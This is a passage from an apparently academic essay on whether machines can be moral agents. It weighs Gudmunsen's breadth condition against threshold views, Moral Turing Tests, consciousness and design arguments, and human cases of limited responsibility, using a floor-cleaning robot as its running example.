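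The totals also don't show which areas a person or machine can be responsible for. Chloe and the assistant both score 6 but share only three areas. Chloe can mind her little brother and put out a fire in a frying pan, while the assistant can run the payroll. Ben scores one more than the assistant, although the assistant can be responsible for money and official forms and he can't. If the office put the assistant in charge of the heating, locks and fire alarms, it might gain a point for looking after a building and match Ben's score, but it would be odd if that made it a moral agent.

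One could instead require the particular areas of responsibility that all human moral agents share. Asha and Ben share seven. But adding more people can only shorten the list. Including somebody who faints at the sight of blood removes first aid, and including somebody with severe memory loss may remove promises. After several billion people, only honesty and not hurting anyone might be left, and a machine could then match what all human moral agents share without having a wide range.

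### Equal status and unequal range

Asha can be responsible for more than Ben can, yet we would normally say that both are moral agents and that neither is more of one than the other. Political philosophers have a similar problem with human equality. If people have different degrees of the property that gives them their moral status, why should others treat them as equals? Floris (2023) calls this the variations objection in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*.

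A popular answer is John Rawls's idea of a range property. Floris defines this as the binary property of having some scalar properties within a specific range. Rawls illustrated it with the points inside a circle. Some are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside. Similarly, if the threshold were 6, Asha and Ben would both be above it, and her extra three points would not affect her status.

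Critics ask why we should attend to the range property rather than the varying capacities beneath it. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, argues that a person's moral or political status should depend on the range property and not directly on those capacities. He explains in a summary of his view, PhilEvents' *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, that respecting people involves a kind of "evaluative abstinence". In what Carter calls opacity respect, we refuse to act on assessments of one another's basic capacities as agents and regard everyone as falling within a certain normal range.

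The idea of a range property explains how Ben can be as much a moral agent as Asha, but not where to draw the circle. Everything inside a circle large enough to include the floor robot would also be treated equally. Carter's explanation also fits moral equality better than it fits blame. It may well be disrespectful to rank our neighbours by their reasoning abilities, but if one of them leaves a gate open and a dog escapes, we often have to ask what that person could understand and control to blame them fairly. It is also hard to see why anyone should abstain from assessing a floor robot when its manufacturer already lists its abilities on the box.

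### How demanding a society makes its tasks

In 1979, the philosopher Daniel Wikler raised a further difficulty for thresholds. Societies let most adults make their own mistakes, but sometimes restrict people with mild intellectual disabilities for their own good. If greater intelligence justified this, a group of exceptionally gifted people could restrict everyone else on the same grounds. The natural reply is that competence has a threshold, so anyone intelligent enough to manage the ordinary tasks of life is fully competent, however much cleverer other people are. But Wikler pointed out that the intelligence required depends on how difficult a society makes those tasks. Many more people need protection in a society that lets contracts become very complicated than in one that simplifies them and softens the consequences of signing a bad one.

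According to *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, Wikler has also applied this to a future in which most people have enhanced their minds. He argues that this majority would be justified in restricting the liberties of the unenhanced for their own good, just as the majority today restricts people it judges incompetent. The paper defends a classical liberal argument for protecting the unenhanced.

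Wikler was writing about freedom from interference, but the same thing happens with ranges of responsibility. Ben misses three areas out of ten. If his country gave up cars and its tax office filled in everyone's forms, he would miss only one out of eight, though his understanding of right and wrong would be unchanged. Changes in knowledge also alter the range. A midwife in 1700 who carried an infection from one mother to the next could not have known it, so under the knowledge condition she was not responsible, though a midwife today could be. Most adults in 1700 would also score zero for driving. It would be absurd to conclude that they fell short of moral agency because the typical adult now has a different range.

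We could judge whether each being's range of responsibility is wide enough by what its own surroundings require. Then the people of 1700 pass, but so may the floor robot, since it has little to do in its surroundings except clean floors. A better reply is that someone from 1700, unlike the floor robot, could learn to drive and to wash their hands between patients. But this reply relies on the ability to extend one's range, not on how wide the range is now.

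Wikler's comparison also works in the other direction. If machines could be responsible for a thousand areas of life, including many that we can't understand, and took themselves as the standard, Asha with her ten areas would look to them much as the floor robot looks to us. She would surely still be a moral agent, so being far narrower than the typical agent doesn't by itself disqualify anyone. A defender of the breadth condition therefore needs a reason for an absolute threshold that doesn't depend on who is typical.

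Perhaps there is no need for an overall threshold. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, den Hartogh (2015) describes and questions the standard view in medical ethics that doctors should assess a patient's abilities without reference to the decision the patient is about to make. The breadth condition similarly assesses an agent as a whole. But if we could decide, for each thing the robot did, whether it had the capacities, control and knowledge to be responsible for it, it isn't obvious what a further verdict on the whole robot would add.

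### Matching human behaviour

Gudmunsen speaks of "performatively equivalent" responses, and Danaher uses a similar phrase in his theory of what we owe to robots. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, he argues that if a robot is roughly performatively equivalent to a being with significant moral status, we should give the robot the same status. "Equivalent" means that the robot consistently behaves like that being, and "roughly" allows for some differences, since no two humans behave exactly alike either. Danaher accepts that moral status may ultimately depend on something inner, such as the capacity to feel pain, but he argues that we can only find out about it from behaviour, which for him includes observable brain activity.

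The theory concerns a robot's moral status, or how we should treat it, rather than its moral agency. It is still a useful comparison because Danaher says that matching a human is sufficient for moral status but not necessary. He also considers how high to set the standard. A high standard would require a robot to match a competent adult, except in irrelevant ways such as fidgeting or sweating. A low one would require it to match only a being with few behaviours, such as a mouse or a chicken. A high standard might avoid much anger and would help restrain our tendency to see minds in machines. But several philosophers hold that when we are unsure whether something has moral status, we should include it, because mistreating a being that matters is worse than being considerate to one that doesn't.

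This argument for a low standard is much weaker for moral agency. If we wrongly treat the floor robot as a moral agent, we may blame something that can't deserve it, and the company that skipped the maintenance may escape blame. Disability rights scholars whom Danaher quotes say it is more dangerous to deny the moral agency of disabled people than to assume it, but they are concerned with protecting people's right to make their own decisions, and the floor robot has no such right unless it also has moral status.

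In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a way of comparing machines with humans as moral agents. In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator questions a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Their Moral Turing Test limits the conversation to morality, and the machine passes if interrogators can't identify it more often than chance. Since being a moral agent involves more than talking, they also considered giving the interrogator descriptions of what a human and a machine had done. But the interrogator might then recognize the machine because it behaved better than the human. So in a third, comparative version, the interrogator judges whether one acted less morally than the other, and the machine passes if interrogators don't rate it as the less moral one.

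Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that even descriptions of actions test the wrong thing, because someone can be very good at saying which actions are right and never help anybody. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that such a test is not sufficient to evaluate an autonomous system. They prefer verification, in which engineers design the system to be transparent and to base its decisions on explicitly represented norms. An inspector could then check which norms the system has without comparing it to a human. This would be more direct evidence of breadth than any imitation, but it is available only for systems built this way.

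The test still has defenders. Bohn, in *The Moral Turing Test*, treats passing it as sufficient for acting morally. Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, makes the weaker claim that such tests can help show that a system is ethically safe but can't prove that it has the moral agency of a human being.

Whoever is right about this, none of the three versions of the test measures the range of responsibility. The cleaning robot could pass the comparative version just by leaving corridors no more dangerous than a human cleaner does. A chatbot could pass the conversational version on topics from euthanasia to parking, yet be able to do almost nothing about any of them. To test for the human equivalence that the breadth condition requires, examiners would have to agree on a list of many areas of life, then sample what the machine does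 across them.

### Lower bars

Some authors set the bar for moral agency well below the human level. Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce argue that some animals are moral agents within their own communities, based partly on Bekoff's observations of play among young coyotes. Coyotes bow to invite one another to play, and if one bows and then bites too hard, others may stop playing with it. If this is moral behaviour, it involves only a few moral reasons, and none of the coyotes could pass a test of human equivalence.

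Floridi and Sanders set an even lower threshold. They count an agent as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or harm, and Gudmunsen takes this to mean that responding to even one moral reason can be enough. The cleaning robot can cause harm, since someone could slip on a wet floor and break a wrist, so it would probably qualify if it could also revise its own rules.

These views confirm that human equivalence is not an agreed minimum. But they don't supply a lower value for t, because neither specifies how many kinds of thing a responsible agent must be able to be responsible for. Bekoff and Pierce are concerned with how animals respond to one another, and Floridi and Sanders don't think a moral agent has to be capable of responsibility at all.

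### The charge of human-centredness

Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel object to starting from properties that humans have and working outwards to animals and machines. They think this builds in a bias towards human beings, and they point out that traditional ideas about which properties count once excluded women and slaves from moral status. Gudmunsen denies that his prototype reflects "rampant anthropocentrism". He says that a non-human could in principle be a moral agent, and that he begins with humans only because the concept was designed for them. Danaher makes a similar reply about moral status. He doubts that there is anywhere else to start, and adds that we can start with humans without requiring everyone else to be like them.

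This reply is good if human equivalence is only a sufficient standard. A robot that matched us would then count as a moral agent, and one that didn't would remain an open case. The reply is poor if we use human equivalence to exclude the floor robot, because then we are requiring human likeness, at least in range. The range of human responsibility also depends on many things besides our moral capacities, such as having hands, raising children slowly and living among strangers.

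Imagine intelligent creatures that live alone on the sea floor. They own nothing, their young fend for themselves from birth, and they meet others of their kind only a few times in their lives. They understand that it is wrong to injure one another, and they feel guilty for years if they do. They would score very low on the list of ten areas, but it is hard to believe that they are not moral agents. A defender of the breadth condition could reply that they would soon acquire other responsibilities if they came to live with us. That may be true, but they seem to be moral agents even if they stay where they are.

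## Whether moral agency requires responsibility, and whether any machine can bear it

Gudmunsen's breadth condition assumes that a moral agent must be capable of responsibility. If that is false, the cleaning robot could be a moral agent without being responsible for anything, and there would be no reason to count the things it could be responsible for. Even if it is true, many philosophers argue that no machine can be responsible for anything.

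### Whether a moral agent must be capable of responsibility

Himma gives the clearest argument that moral agency requires responsibility. Moral standards govern only the behaviour of moral agents. Anything subject to these standards has duties, which means that the standards should guide what it does and that others should evaluate it accordingly. Himma concludes that anything subject to moral standards is accountable for its behaviour. Véliz, Rowlands and Collins also tie moral agency to responsibility in their definitions.

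The step from having duties to being accountable is less secure than the argument's other steps. A six-year-old who knows that hitting is wrong has a duty not to hit his sister, yet most people would hesitate to blame him fully for hitting her. Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an agent might have moral obligations without being accountable.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separate them on purpose. They start from the idea that what counts as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning how much detail an observer takes into account. Someone who describes human moral agents in great detail will find that only human beings fit the description. With less detail, only their three conditions remain, which they call interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. (Behdadi and Munthe rename the second "independence", since it is much weaker than autonomy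 in the philosophical sense.)

A good cleaning robot meets all three criteria. It bumps into chairs and wets floors (interactivity), starts work at ten without anyone pressing a button (autonomy), and stops trying a door on Fridays after finding it locked every Friday (adaptability). Since it can also cause harm, Floridi and Sanders would call it a moral agent. But they would not hold it responsible for a wet floor, because they think responsibility requires certain mental states. They would call the robot a source of evil and recommend repairing it, disconnecting it or deleting its software.

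Susan and Michael Anderson, who have tried to build machines that follow ethical principles, similarly separate doing the right thing from deserving credit for it. They accept that a machine would need intentions and free will to be responsible. But they argue that a machine without either could still act correctly and cite a sound principle to justify what it did.

Christian List's view is closer to Himma's. In 2021, he defined a moral agent as an agent with "the capacity to make normative judgements about ..." and to respond appropriately to them. He also thinks responsibility requires enough information and enough control, so a moral agent could in principle be incapable of it.

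Gudmunsen makes three replies, mostly to Floridi and Sanders. Like Mark Coeckelbergh, he worries that they have redefined moral agency, since people commonly think, before they have any theory, that moral agents can be responsible. He cites no evidence about what people think, and he accepts that a theory may depart from common opinion if it gains enough by doing so. But Floridi and Sanders seem to gain little, because one can say nearly everything they want to say about the robot by calling it a machine that causes harm and needs repair.

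His warning that a weak definition invites the charge of begging the question is good strategic advice, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong. His best reason is the practical one, that moral agency without responsibility would be an "eccentric" kind. People treat a neighbour as a moral agent when, for example, they thank her or ask for her reasons, and hardly any of this treatment would make sense with Floridi and Sanders's robot.

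The disagreement with List is smaller than it looks. An agent that can respond appropriately to its own moral judgements already has some control over what it does, and Gudmunsen adds that any agent can know things. It is hard to describe a being that meets List's definition but could never be responsible for anything. One candidate is a machine whose operators always feed it false information. It judges well and acts on its judgements, but never knows what its actions do. Yet, like the prisoner in chains, it could be responsible without any change in itself, as soon as the operators stopped lying.

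Gudmunsen ends by stipulating that he is interested in "responsible moral agents", whatever "moral agent" means on its own. This is a reasonable way to settle a dispute that is largely about a word. Anyone who prefers Floridi and Sanders's usage can take the breadth condition to apply only to responsible moral agents.

### Asking about practices instead

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate has produced little that anyone could act on. They find its key concepts so confused that it is often unclear whether opponents are answering the same question. Meanwhile, hospitals, courts and armies are using more and more autonomous machines. Behdadi and Munthe propose asking instead how far, and in what ways, machines should take part in human practices that normally assume moral agency, such as assigning responsibility.

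For the cleaning robot, the question of responsibility divides into smaller ones: whether it should keep a record of its mistakes, whether a tenant should take a complaint about the stairs to the robot or to the manager, whether the robot should apologise, and whether anyone should resent it. The answers may differ, since it could be sensible to complain to a robot that can change its route the same evening but silly to expect remorse from it.

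If we decided about each practice separately, we might never need a verdict on whether the robot can be responsible for enough kinds of thing. But whether to blame a machine still depends partly on whether it can deserve blame. A company might find it convenient to let its robot take the blame for skipped maintenance, but that would not make it fair. Stenseke, in a thesis on machines with capacities for moral reasoning, proposes a theory that connects the approaches based on capacities and on practices. Some such combination seems necessary, so it is still worth asking whether anything prevents machines from being responsible.

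### Consciousness and punishment

Himma has two reasons for thinking that only conscious beings can be moral agents. He holds that it is "conceptually impossible to reward or punish something that is not conscious", so nothing else can be accountable. He also thinks that the idea of deliberation involves conscious reasoning. Behdadi and Munthe list him among those who require consciousness only for responsibility, but he calls consciousness "a necessary condition for being a moral agent". He doesn't permanently rule out machines, since he thinks a sufficiently sophisticated one might be conscious.

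Rob Sparrow argues that machines without conscious emotions cannot suffer punishment, empathise or truly appreciate moral reasons. Carissa Véliz uses the philosopher's "zombie", an imaginary being that behaves and functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. In her view, a being that doesn't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

If any of these arguments works, it applies to every action of a machine that isn't conscious, so the robot would be no more responsible for the corridor than for a broken promise. But the argument from punishment covers only accountability. Even if a fine or a scolding means nothing to the robot, its carelessness could still reflect its character (attributability), or the manager could still ask it to justify what it did (answerability). And accountability itself may not depend on the possibility of punishment, since people blame tyrants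 who died centuries ago. Semler similarly argues that if praise is meant to make someone happy, praising a machine that feels nothing is useless, but the machine may still be praiseworthy.

Véliz's argument applies to all of these senses of responsibility, because a being that can't act for moral reasons would not be responsible in any of them. Semler responds by arguing that four capacities moral agency seems to need can each exist without consciousness.

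Semler finds nothing that requires feeling in action, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons or moral understanding, though feeling often helps people do these things well. People can act on wants and beliefs they don't feel. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any particular feeling of wanting it, and the belief that Switzerland is a country feels like nothing at all. A person can also have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any, and a being that had never been in pain could still know what pain does to people, that they try to avoid it and that causing it is usually wrong. Responding to moral reasons involves noticing what matters morally, treating it as a reason and adjusting one's decision to it. Moral understanding includes being able to explain why an act is wrong and to apply the explanation to a new case.

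Véliz thinks a moral agent must be conscious, but that a basic sense of pleasure and pain is enough to act competently in every moral domain. A more selective requirement might imply that a machine that had never felt pain couldn't be responsible for hurting people but could be responsible for breaking contracts. Semler asks how such basic experience could be enough. Someone who has only ever been a bit sad doesn't thereby understand depression. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can understand that it is wrong to make one suffer. If people can understand harms they have never felt, it is unclear why moral agency should require having felt anything.

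Véliz could reply that we at least learn from feeling what it is for anything to matter. Semler has no decisive answer, and acknowledges that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. The argument also will not persuade those who, like Strawson and Shoemaker, put emotions at the centre of responsibility. But it does show that defenders of the requirement have to explain what feeling adds if a machine can do everything else.

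Gudmunsen attacks the consciousness requirement differently, with what he calls the Epistemic Challenge. In its usual form, the argument is that people competently decide who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. He accepts the objection that people do know that other people are conscious, and restricts the argument to non-humans. He rejects a further objection, that a condition can be real even if it is hard to check, but this objection seems good. A banknote is genuine only if the right institution issued it, even in a shop where nobody can tell a good forgery from the real thing.

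### Design and upbringing

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä allow that engineers might one day give a robot every capacity a moral agent needs. They argue that the robot would still not be responsible for anything, because engineers gave it those capacities.

Hakli and Mäkelä borrow a thought experiment from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard and enjoys it. Her colleague Beth has many other interests. After failing to persuade Beth to change, their dean hires scientists who secretly rewrite her values until she is psychologically just like Ann. Yet only Ann seems autonomous in the philosophical sense. Since the two are now alike, the difference must lie in how they came to be that way. Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot is in Beth's position from the start.

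The usual reply is that human beings didn't choose their characters either, since genes, parents and circumstances shaped them. If such a history removes responsibility, nobody is responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that they don't object to outside causes in general, only to those that prevent an agent's choices from coming from its own authentic goals. Gudmunsen observes that this addresses a worry about determinism but doesn't explain how a designer differs from a parent.

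The comparison with Beth also has a weakness, because the scientists overrode values she already had, whereas a new robot has no earlier values. John Martin Fischer relies on this difference when he treats manipulated and designed agents differently. In another of Mele's stories, a goddess called Diana assembles a human embryo so that thirty years later the resulting man, Ernie, will deliberate rationally and do something she wants. Mele thinks that compatibilists, who believe responsibility is possible in a deterministic world, should accept that Ernie is responsible.

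Gudmunsen disagrees about Ernie, and looks for a condition that excludes him without excluding everyone with parents. He proposes that an agent isn't autonomous with respect to an action, and so can't be responsible for it, if another agent's action was its causal source. Following Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, he takes the causal source to be the earlier factor with the strongest and most stable relation to the action, so that the action would vary with it in many different circumstances. When someone goes home after work, the causal source is usually their own decision. A colleague's suggestion may have contributed, but on most evenings the person would have gone home without it. If a kidnapper was going to take the person home regardless, the causal source would be the kidnapper's action.

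Suppose the robot puts off cleaning the corridor one night because its programmers wrote a rule that it must recharge when its battery falls below 20%. If they had written a different rule, it would have behaved differently that night and on most others. The causal source is the programmers' action, so the robot isn't responsible. Suppose instead that the robot has learned over three years how long the corridor takes to dry in damp weather, and puts off the job because it predicts that the floor would still be wet at seven. A different record of damp nights would change its decision, but small changes to what the programmers wrote would not. The causal source then seems to be the robot's own learning or the weather, neither of which is another agent.

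Gudmunsen expects most machines to fail his condition for responsibility. He counts even advanced machine learning systems as designed, and thinks the best hope for a responsible machine is to let it evolve in a simulation. But his condition applies to each action separately, and he treats upbringing the same way. Parents may be the causal source of a few of our habits and tastes, which leaves us responsible for most of what we do, whereas a cult that indoctrinates a child from birth may be the causal source of nearly everything the child later does.

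Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would remove all of a robot's responsibilities at once, but it can't be defended well against the point about parents. Gudmunsen's version can, but it would remove only some of those responsibilities. It is also hard to apply, because nobody has a reliable way to find the strongest cause of what a complicated system does, and Hannah Tierney and David Glick have raised technical objections to how Deery and Nahmias weigh causes against each other.

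### Moral deference

Gudmunsen also thinks that many machines aren't responsible because they take their moral views from people. His example is an imaginary Moral Decision Machine. Its designers build a database of human moral decisions from several centuries, with the facts of each situation. When the machine faces a new situation, it finds the closest match and does whatever the person did. In a hostage crisis, it might start by copying a cautious negotiator. If the hostage-taker refused to surrender, it might then copy a more aggressive negotiator who stormed the building.

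The machine's behavior would look erratic, but Gudmunsen argues that it would respond to moral reasons about as well as people do. He still denies that it would be responsible, because it would treat what someone else did as conclusive evidence of what is right.

Philosophers disagree about why it is bad to defer to others on moral questions. Alison Hills thinks that people who do so lack moral understanding. Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa stress how hard it is to tell who is a moral expert. Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen object that the resulting beliefs don't express the person's own character. Gudmunsen thinks only the last objection counts against his machine. He argues that the machine responds well enough to moral reasons to count as understanding them, and that any human is an expert compared with a machine that has no other access to morality.

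But people who defer don't usually escape responsibility. If a landlord turns a sick tenant out into the snow because a priest he trusts told him it was right, we blame the landlord as well as the priest. One could reply that the landlord could think for himself and the machine can't. But then the machine escapes responsibility because it has no moral outlook of its own, and its deference is only a result of that.

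Gudmunsen's position may be inconsistent. He defends the machine's ability to respond to moral reasons by saying that its database belongs to it as much as a human's brain belongs to the human. Yet he denies that the machine is responsible on the grounds that its actions don't come from its own capacities or values. He could reply that a part of the machine may still contain other people's values, but a human brain also contains much that parents and teachers put there.

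The Moral Decision Machine defers on every moral question, so if the argument is sound, it has no responsibilities. Other machines may defer on only some. A hospital robot might follow an ethics committee's ruling on who gets scarce blood, but decide for itself whether to interrupt a delivery to help a patient who has fallen. Deference would at most remove its responsibility for allocating the blood. Gudmunsen suspects that machines defer if humans control them directly, train them by giving feedback or supply the data they act on, though he regards the last as a borderline case.

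### Commitment

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) focuses on large language models and similar systems, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). He argues that only an agent that can commit itself to something can be morally responsible. Commitment requires that the agent's thoughts mean something to it and that it can regard its actions as its own. He believes that language models meet neither condition.

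Keshet contrasts a person who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" with a thermometer that shows 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the temperature is really 15°C, the thermometer is only faulty, because the number on its display has meaning only for us. Keshet thinks the output of a language model is like that number. We can judge whether an answer is true or kind, but the model doesn't commit itself to anything by giving it. It also doesn't choose its words in the relevant sense. At each step, it calculates how probable each token is and picks one, often partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, but this randomness doesn't make the model their author.

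This would rule out every responsibility for the systems it covers, because a model that can't commit itself to anything can't commit itself to keeping a floor dry. It doesn't cover a floor robot with an ordinary route planner, but the comparison with the thermometer would count against that robot too.

Keshet's account of how these models work is incomplete. He describes training as learning to predict human text, with sampling only afterwards. But developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples whole answers during training and software adjusts it towards those that earn a reward. Such a model learns what succeeds at a task as well as what people tend to write. This weakens his argument that the models capture only statistical patterns in language, but it doesn't refute him, because a system could learn to succeed without committing itself to anything.

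He also offers a more practical sign that commitment is missing. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. This is a fair test, and people sometimes fail it. But a system could pass it on some subjects and fail it on others, for example by standing firmly by what it had said about patients' privacy while contradicting itself about promises. The test therefore supports conclusions only about particular subjects, whereas Keshet's claim about meaning is all-or-nothing.

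### Rule-following and free will

Other philosophers think machines are closer to responsibility than these arguments suggest. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), Dane Leigh Gogoshin examines how people hold one another responsible in practice, and concludes that the conditions for responsibility are much weaker than philosophers usually assume. On this view, praise and blame mostly reflect and encourage reliable obedience to moral rules, so robots that could follow those rules reliably could be responsible enough to belong to the moral community, despite their other shortcomings.

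A manager who reprimands a cleaner for forgetting the warning sign rarely asks whether the cleaner's values are authentic, but this may be because she can safely assume that an adult has the other capacities that matter. Bar staff don't ask grey-haired customers for proof of age, but there is still a minimum age for buying a drink. A practice may also require too little to be fair, as Fischer and Ravizza said about Strawson. If Gogoshin is right, though, responsibility probably comes one area at a time. For example, a robot could follow the rules about floors perfectly without grasping the rules about secrets.

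List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, removes a different obstacle. He says that a system has free will if it meets three conditions: it acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it can take more than one course of action, and those states make the difference to what it does. If the robot puts off cleaning the corridor because its goal is to leave a dry floor by seven, it controls this action if it would not have done so without that goal and would have done so on similar nights when it had the goal.

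List argues that a computer whose program fixes each step can still have more than one course open to it, because only a very detailed description leaves it a single course. If we know the full state of the robot's chips, only one thing can happen next. If we know only that its battery is half full, the corridor is dirty and its goal is to finish by seven, it may either clean or recharge. We also explain human choices at this coarser level, without mentioning individual neurons. The same point can be made against Keshet's argument. The fact that a model calculates probabilities doesn't by itself show that it has no beliefs or reasons, just as the firing of neurons doesn't show that people have none.

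List would attribute free will to a system only when explaining it as an agent that makes choices is clearly better than explaining it in some other way. A thermostat and a simple chess computer fail this test because we can describe both perfectly well as mechanisms. A floor robot that follows a fixed route would also fail, because it is too simple and not because its scope is narrow. List allows that a system's agency and its scope for choice can be rich or narrow, so a very complex machine could in principle have free will about floors and nothing else.

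He also doesn't infer responsibility from free will. Great apes plausibly meet all three conditions, but he thinks animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. His argument therefore doesn't show that any machine is responsible for anything. It does suggest that being made of deterministic parts doesn't rule out responsibility. He adds that free will, as he defines it, doesn't require consciousness.

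### When breadth makes a difference

If Véliz or Keshet is right, R(x), the set of actions for which x could be responsible, is empty for every machine their arguments cover. These machines would then fail to be moral agents even if the threshold t were 1, meaning that a moral agent had to be able to bear only one kind of responsibility.

Arguments that remove only some responsibilities have a different effect, which depends on the threshold for moral agency. If the designers' actions are the causal source of what the household robot does in nine of its twelve kinds of chore, it is left with responsibility for three. It then fails a threshold of 10, which it would have passed if its design hadn't mattered, but still passes a threshold of 1.

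If none of the arguments works, the household robot keeps all twelve responsibilities and the floor robot keeps its one. The floor robot is then a moral agent if t is 1 and it can respond to moral reasons well enough, but not if t is higher. This is the only case in which breadth alone could exclude it. Anyone who relies on the breadth condition to deny that the robot is a moral agent therefore has to grant, at least for the sake of argument, that it can be to blame for the wet corridor. People who think that no machine can be responsible for anything don't need the condition.

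## Evidence from people whose responsibility is limited

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that ordinary adults can be responsible for things. Human cases are therefore a good way to test the breadth condition without first settling whether machines need feelings. Some people can be responsible for much less than others. A ten-year-old may be responsible for feeding a rabbit but not for the mortgage, and a man with a severe phobia may be reliable in everything that doesn't involve leaving home.

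How these cases bear on the breadth condition depends on whether the capacity for responsibility is one general power or a collection of separate abilities. If it is one power, anyone who has it can be responsible for many kinds of thing. The breadth condition would then be true of people but redundant, because asking whether they could be responsible for anything would give the same answers. If it is a collection (one ability for noticing distress, say, and another for keeping track of promises), people can have more or fewer of these abilities, and the condition could exclude somebody who has only a few. Gudmunsen doesn't say which he has in mind. His remark that humans are generally adaptive suggests a single power, but he needs a threshold only if the range of things people can be responsible for can vary.

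### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Fischer and Ravizza think control depends on the process that actually produces an action. They divide responsiveness to reasons into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Their standard for receptivity is fairly high. The agent must regularly recognise good reasons to act differently across a range of imaginary situations, in a pattern that makes sense, and some of those reasons must be moral. Someone who recognised a small burn as a reason to let go of a pan, but didn't recognise a bad burn as one, would fail.

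Their standard for reactivity is much lower. It requires only one possible situation in which the same process would lead the agent to act differently because there was good reason to. They call the combined standard moderate reasons-responsiveness.

They ask for so little reactivity because they believe that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a process that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Kant similarly asks whether a man who says that his lust is irresistible would control it if he knew he would be hanged for it straight afterwards. The legal theorist Stephen Morse makes the same point about an addict with a gun to his head.

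In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) quote and answer Alfred Mele's counterexample of a man called Fred. Fred's agoraphobia is so powerful that he hasn't left his house in ten years, whatever his family offer him. He misses his daughter's wedding. He would have left the house if a raging fire had broken out that day, because he fears fires even more than going outside. So Fred would have reacted to a good reason to leave in at least one situation, and he seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible, provided that he isn't to blame for having the phobia.

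Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home but not blameworthy for it. In their sense, a person can be responsible for something morally neutral, so responsibility doesn't imply blame. They want to distinguish Fred, whose fear is very strong, from someone who has an irresistible urge or whose brain a manipulator is controlling.

There is such a difference, but the reply leaves open what most people want to know, which is whether Fred was able enough to go to the wedding to be blamed for missing it. Fischer and Ravizza leave that question to a theory of blameworthiness, which they suggest could take into account how drastic an incentive he needs. The size of Fred's range of responsibility therefore depends on what we count. His phobia hardly reduces the range of things he is responsible for in their sense, but it removes nearly everything that people do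 outdoors from the range of things he could be to blame for.

Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, reject the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. They ask why the same wouldn't then be true of receptivity, so that anyone who could recognise one moral reason could recognise them all. Fischer and Ravizza don't accept that conclusion. Brink and Nelkin also see no reason to think the claim is true of human psychology, since someone could have a fear that only the threat of death would overcome. They seem to be right. The fire shows that one of Fred's fears can overcome another, which is poor evidence of what he could do out of love for his daughter.

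The claim that reactivity is all of a piece would do little to support the breadth condition even if it were true. Gudmunsen cites Fischer and Ravizza for the idea that an agent that can respond to one moral reason can respond to many, but the claim is only about acting on reasons that the agent already recognises. The floor robot's main limitation is in recognising them. It could easily drive to somebody's office at three o'clock, but it can't tell that anyone has promised to be there.

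### Competence as a matter of degree

Brink and Nelkin argue that it is fair to blame people only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Having that opportunity requires normative competence, which is the ability to recognise wrongdoing and act on that knowledge. It also requires situational control, which people may lack if, for example, someone is threatening them. Responsibility comes in degrees because competence and control do.

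Brink and Nelkin propose that a competent agent regularly recognises good reasons and acts on them. They think it would be too strict to require agents to act on every good reason, and too lenient to require them to act on one in just a single possible situation. They leave "regularly" vague on purpose. They also suggest sorting the possible situations by the kind of reason at stake. For instance, to decide whether fear excused somebody, we might look only at how that person would cope with fears of a similar kind and strength.

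Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fred has good reason to be honest in 40 situations and good reason to leave the house in 40. Suppose also that the floor robot has 40 reasons to keep floors safe and 40 reasons to keep promises. We assume for the sake of argument that the robot can recognise reasons at all.

| Agent and kind of reason | Recognises the reason | Acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fred, honesty | 40 | 37 |
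| Fred, leaving the house | 40 | 1 |
| Robot, safe floors | 38 | 38 |
| Robot, promises | 0 | 0 |

Fred and the robot each act on 38 of the 80 reasons, and each is excellent in one area and hopeless or nearly hopeless in the other. But Fred recognises all 80 reasons, and on the day of the wedding he knows exactly why he ought to be there. The robot doesn't know that it is missing anything. Fred's broad understanding, despite an obstacle to acting on it in one area, seems better grounds for calling him a moral agent than the number of reasons he acts on.

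Brink and Nelkin also question the sharp line that Strawson's followers draw between excuses and exemptions. On their view, an exemption is just an excuse that covers many actions or lasts a long time. They compare conditions by how many kinds of action each affects, how long it lasts, and whether the obstacle lies inside or outside the agent. Dementia caused by dehydration affects almost everything a person does but soon passes, whereas a phobia affects one area of life and may never go away. Childhood lasts for years and affects a great deal, though less as the child grows.

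If that is right, there is a continuous series of cases from someone with one excuse to someone with an excuse for everything. The breadth condition is then the claim that, at some point in the series, a person has too many excuses to be a moral agent. That is plausible for someone with an excuse for everything, but Brink and Nelkin's account gives no reason to expect a particular point at which moral agency is lost.

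They also consider that the competence a person needs may depend on the situation. Teenagers are generally worse than adults at resisting pressure from their friends. A fourteen-year-old who steals a lipstick may therefore be fully to blame if she was alone, but less so if four friends were egging her on. A list of the kinds of action for which she can be responsible would have to specify whether friends were pressuring her.

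### Capacities that vary with circumstances

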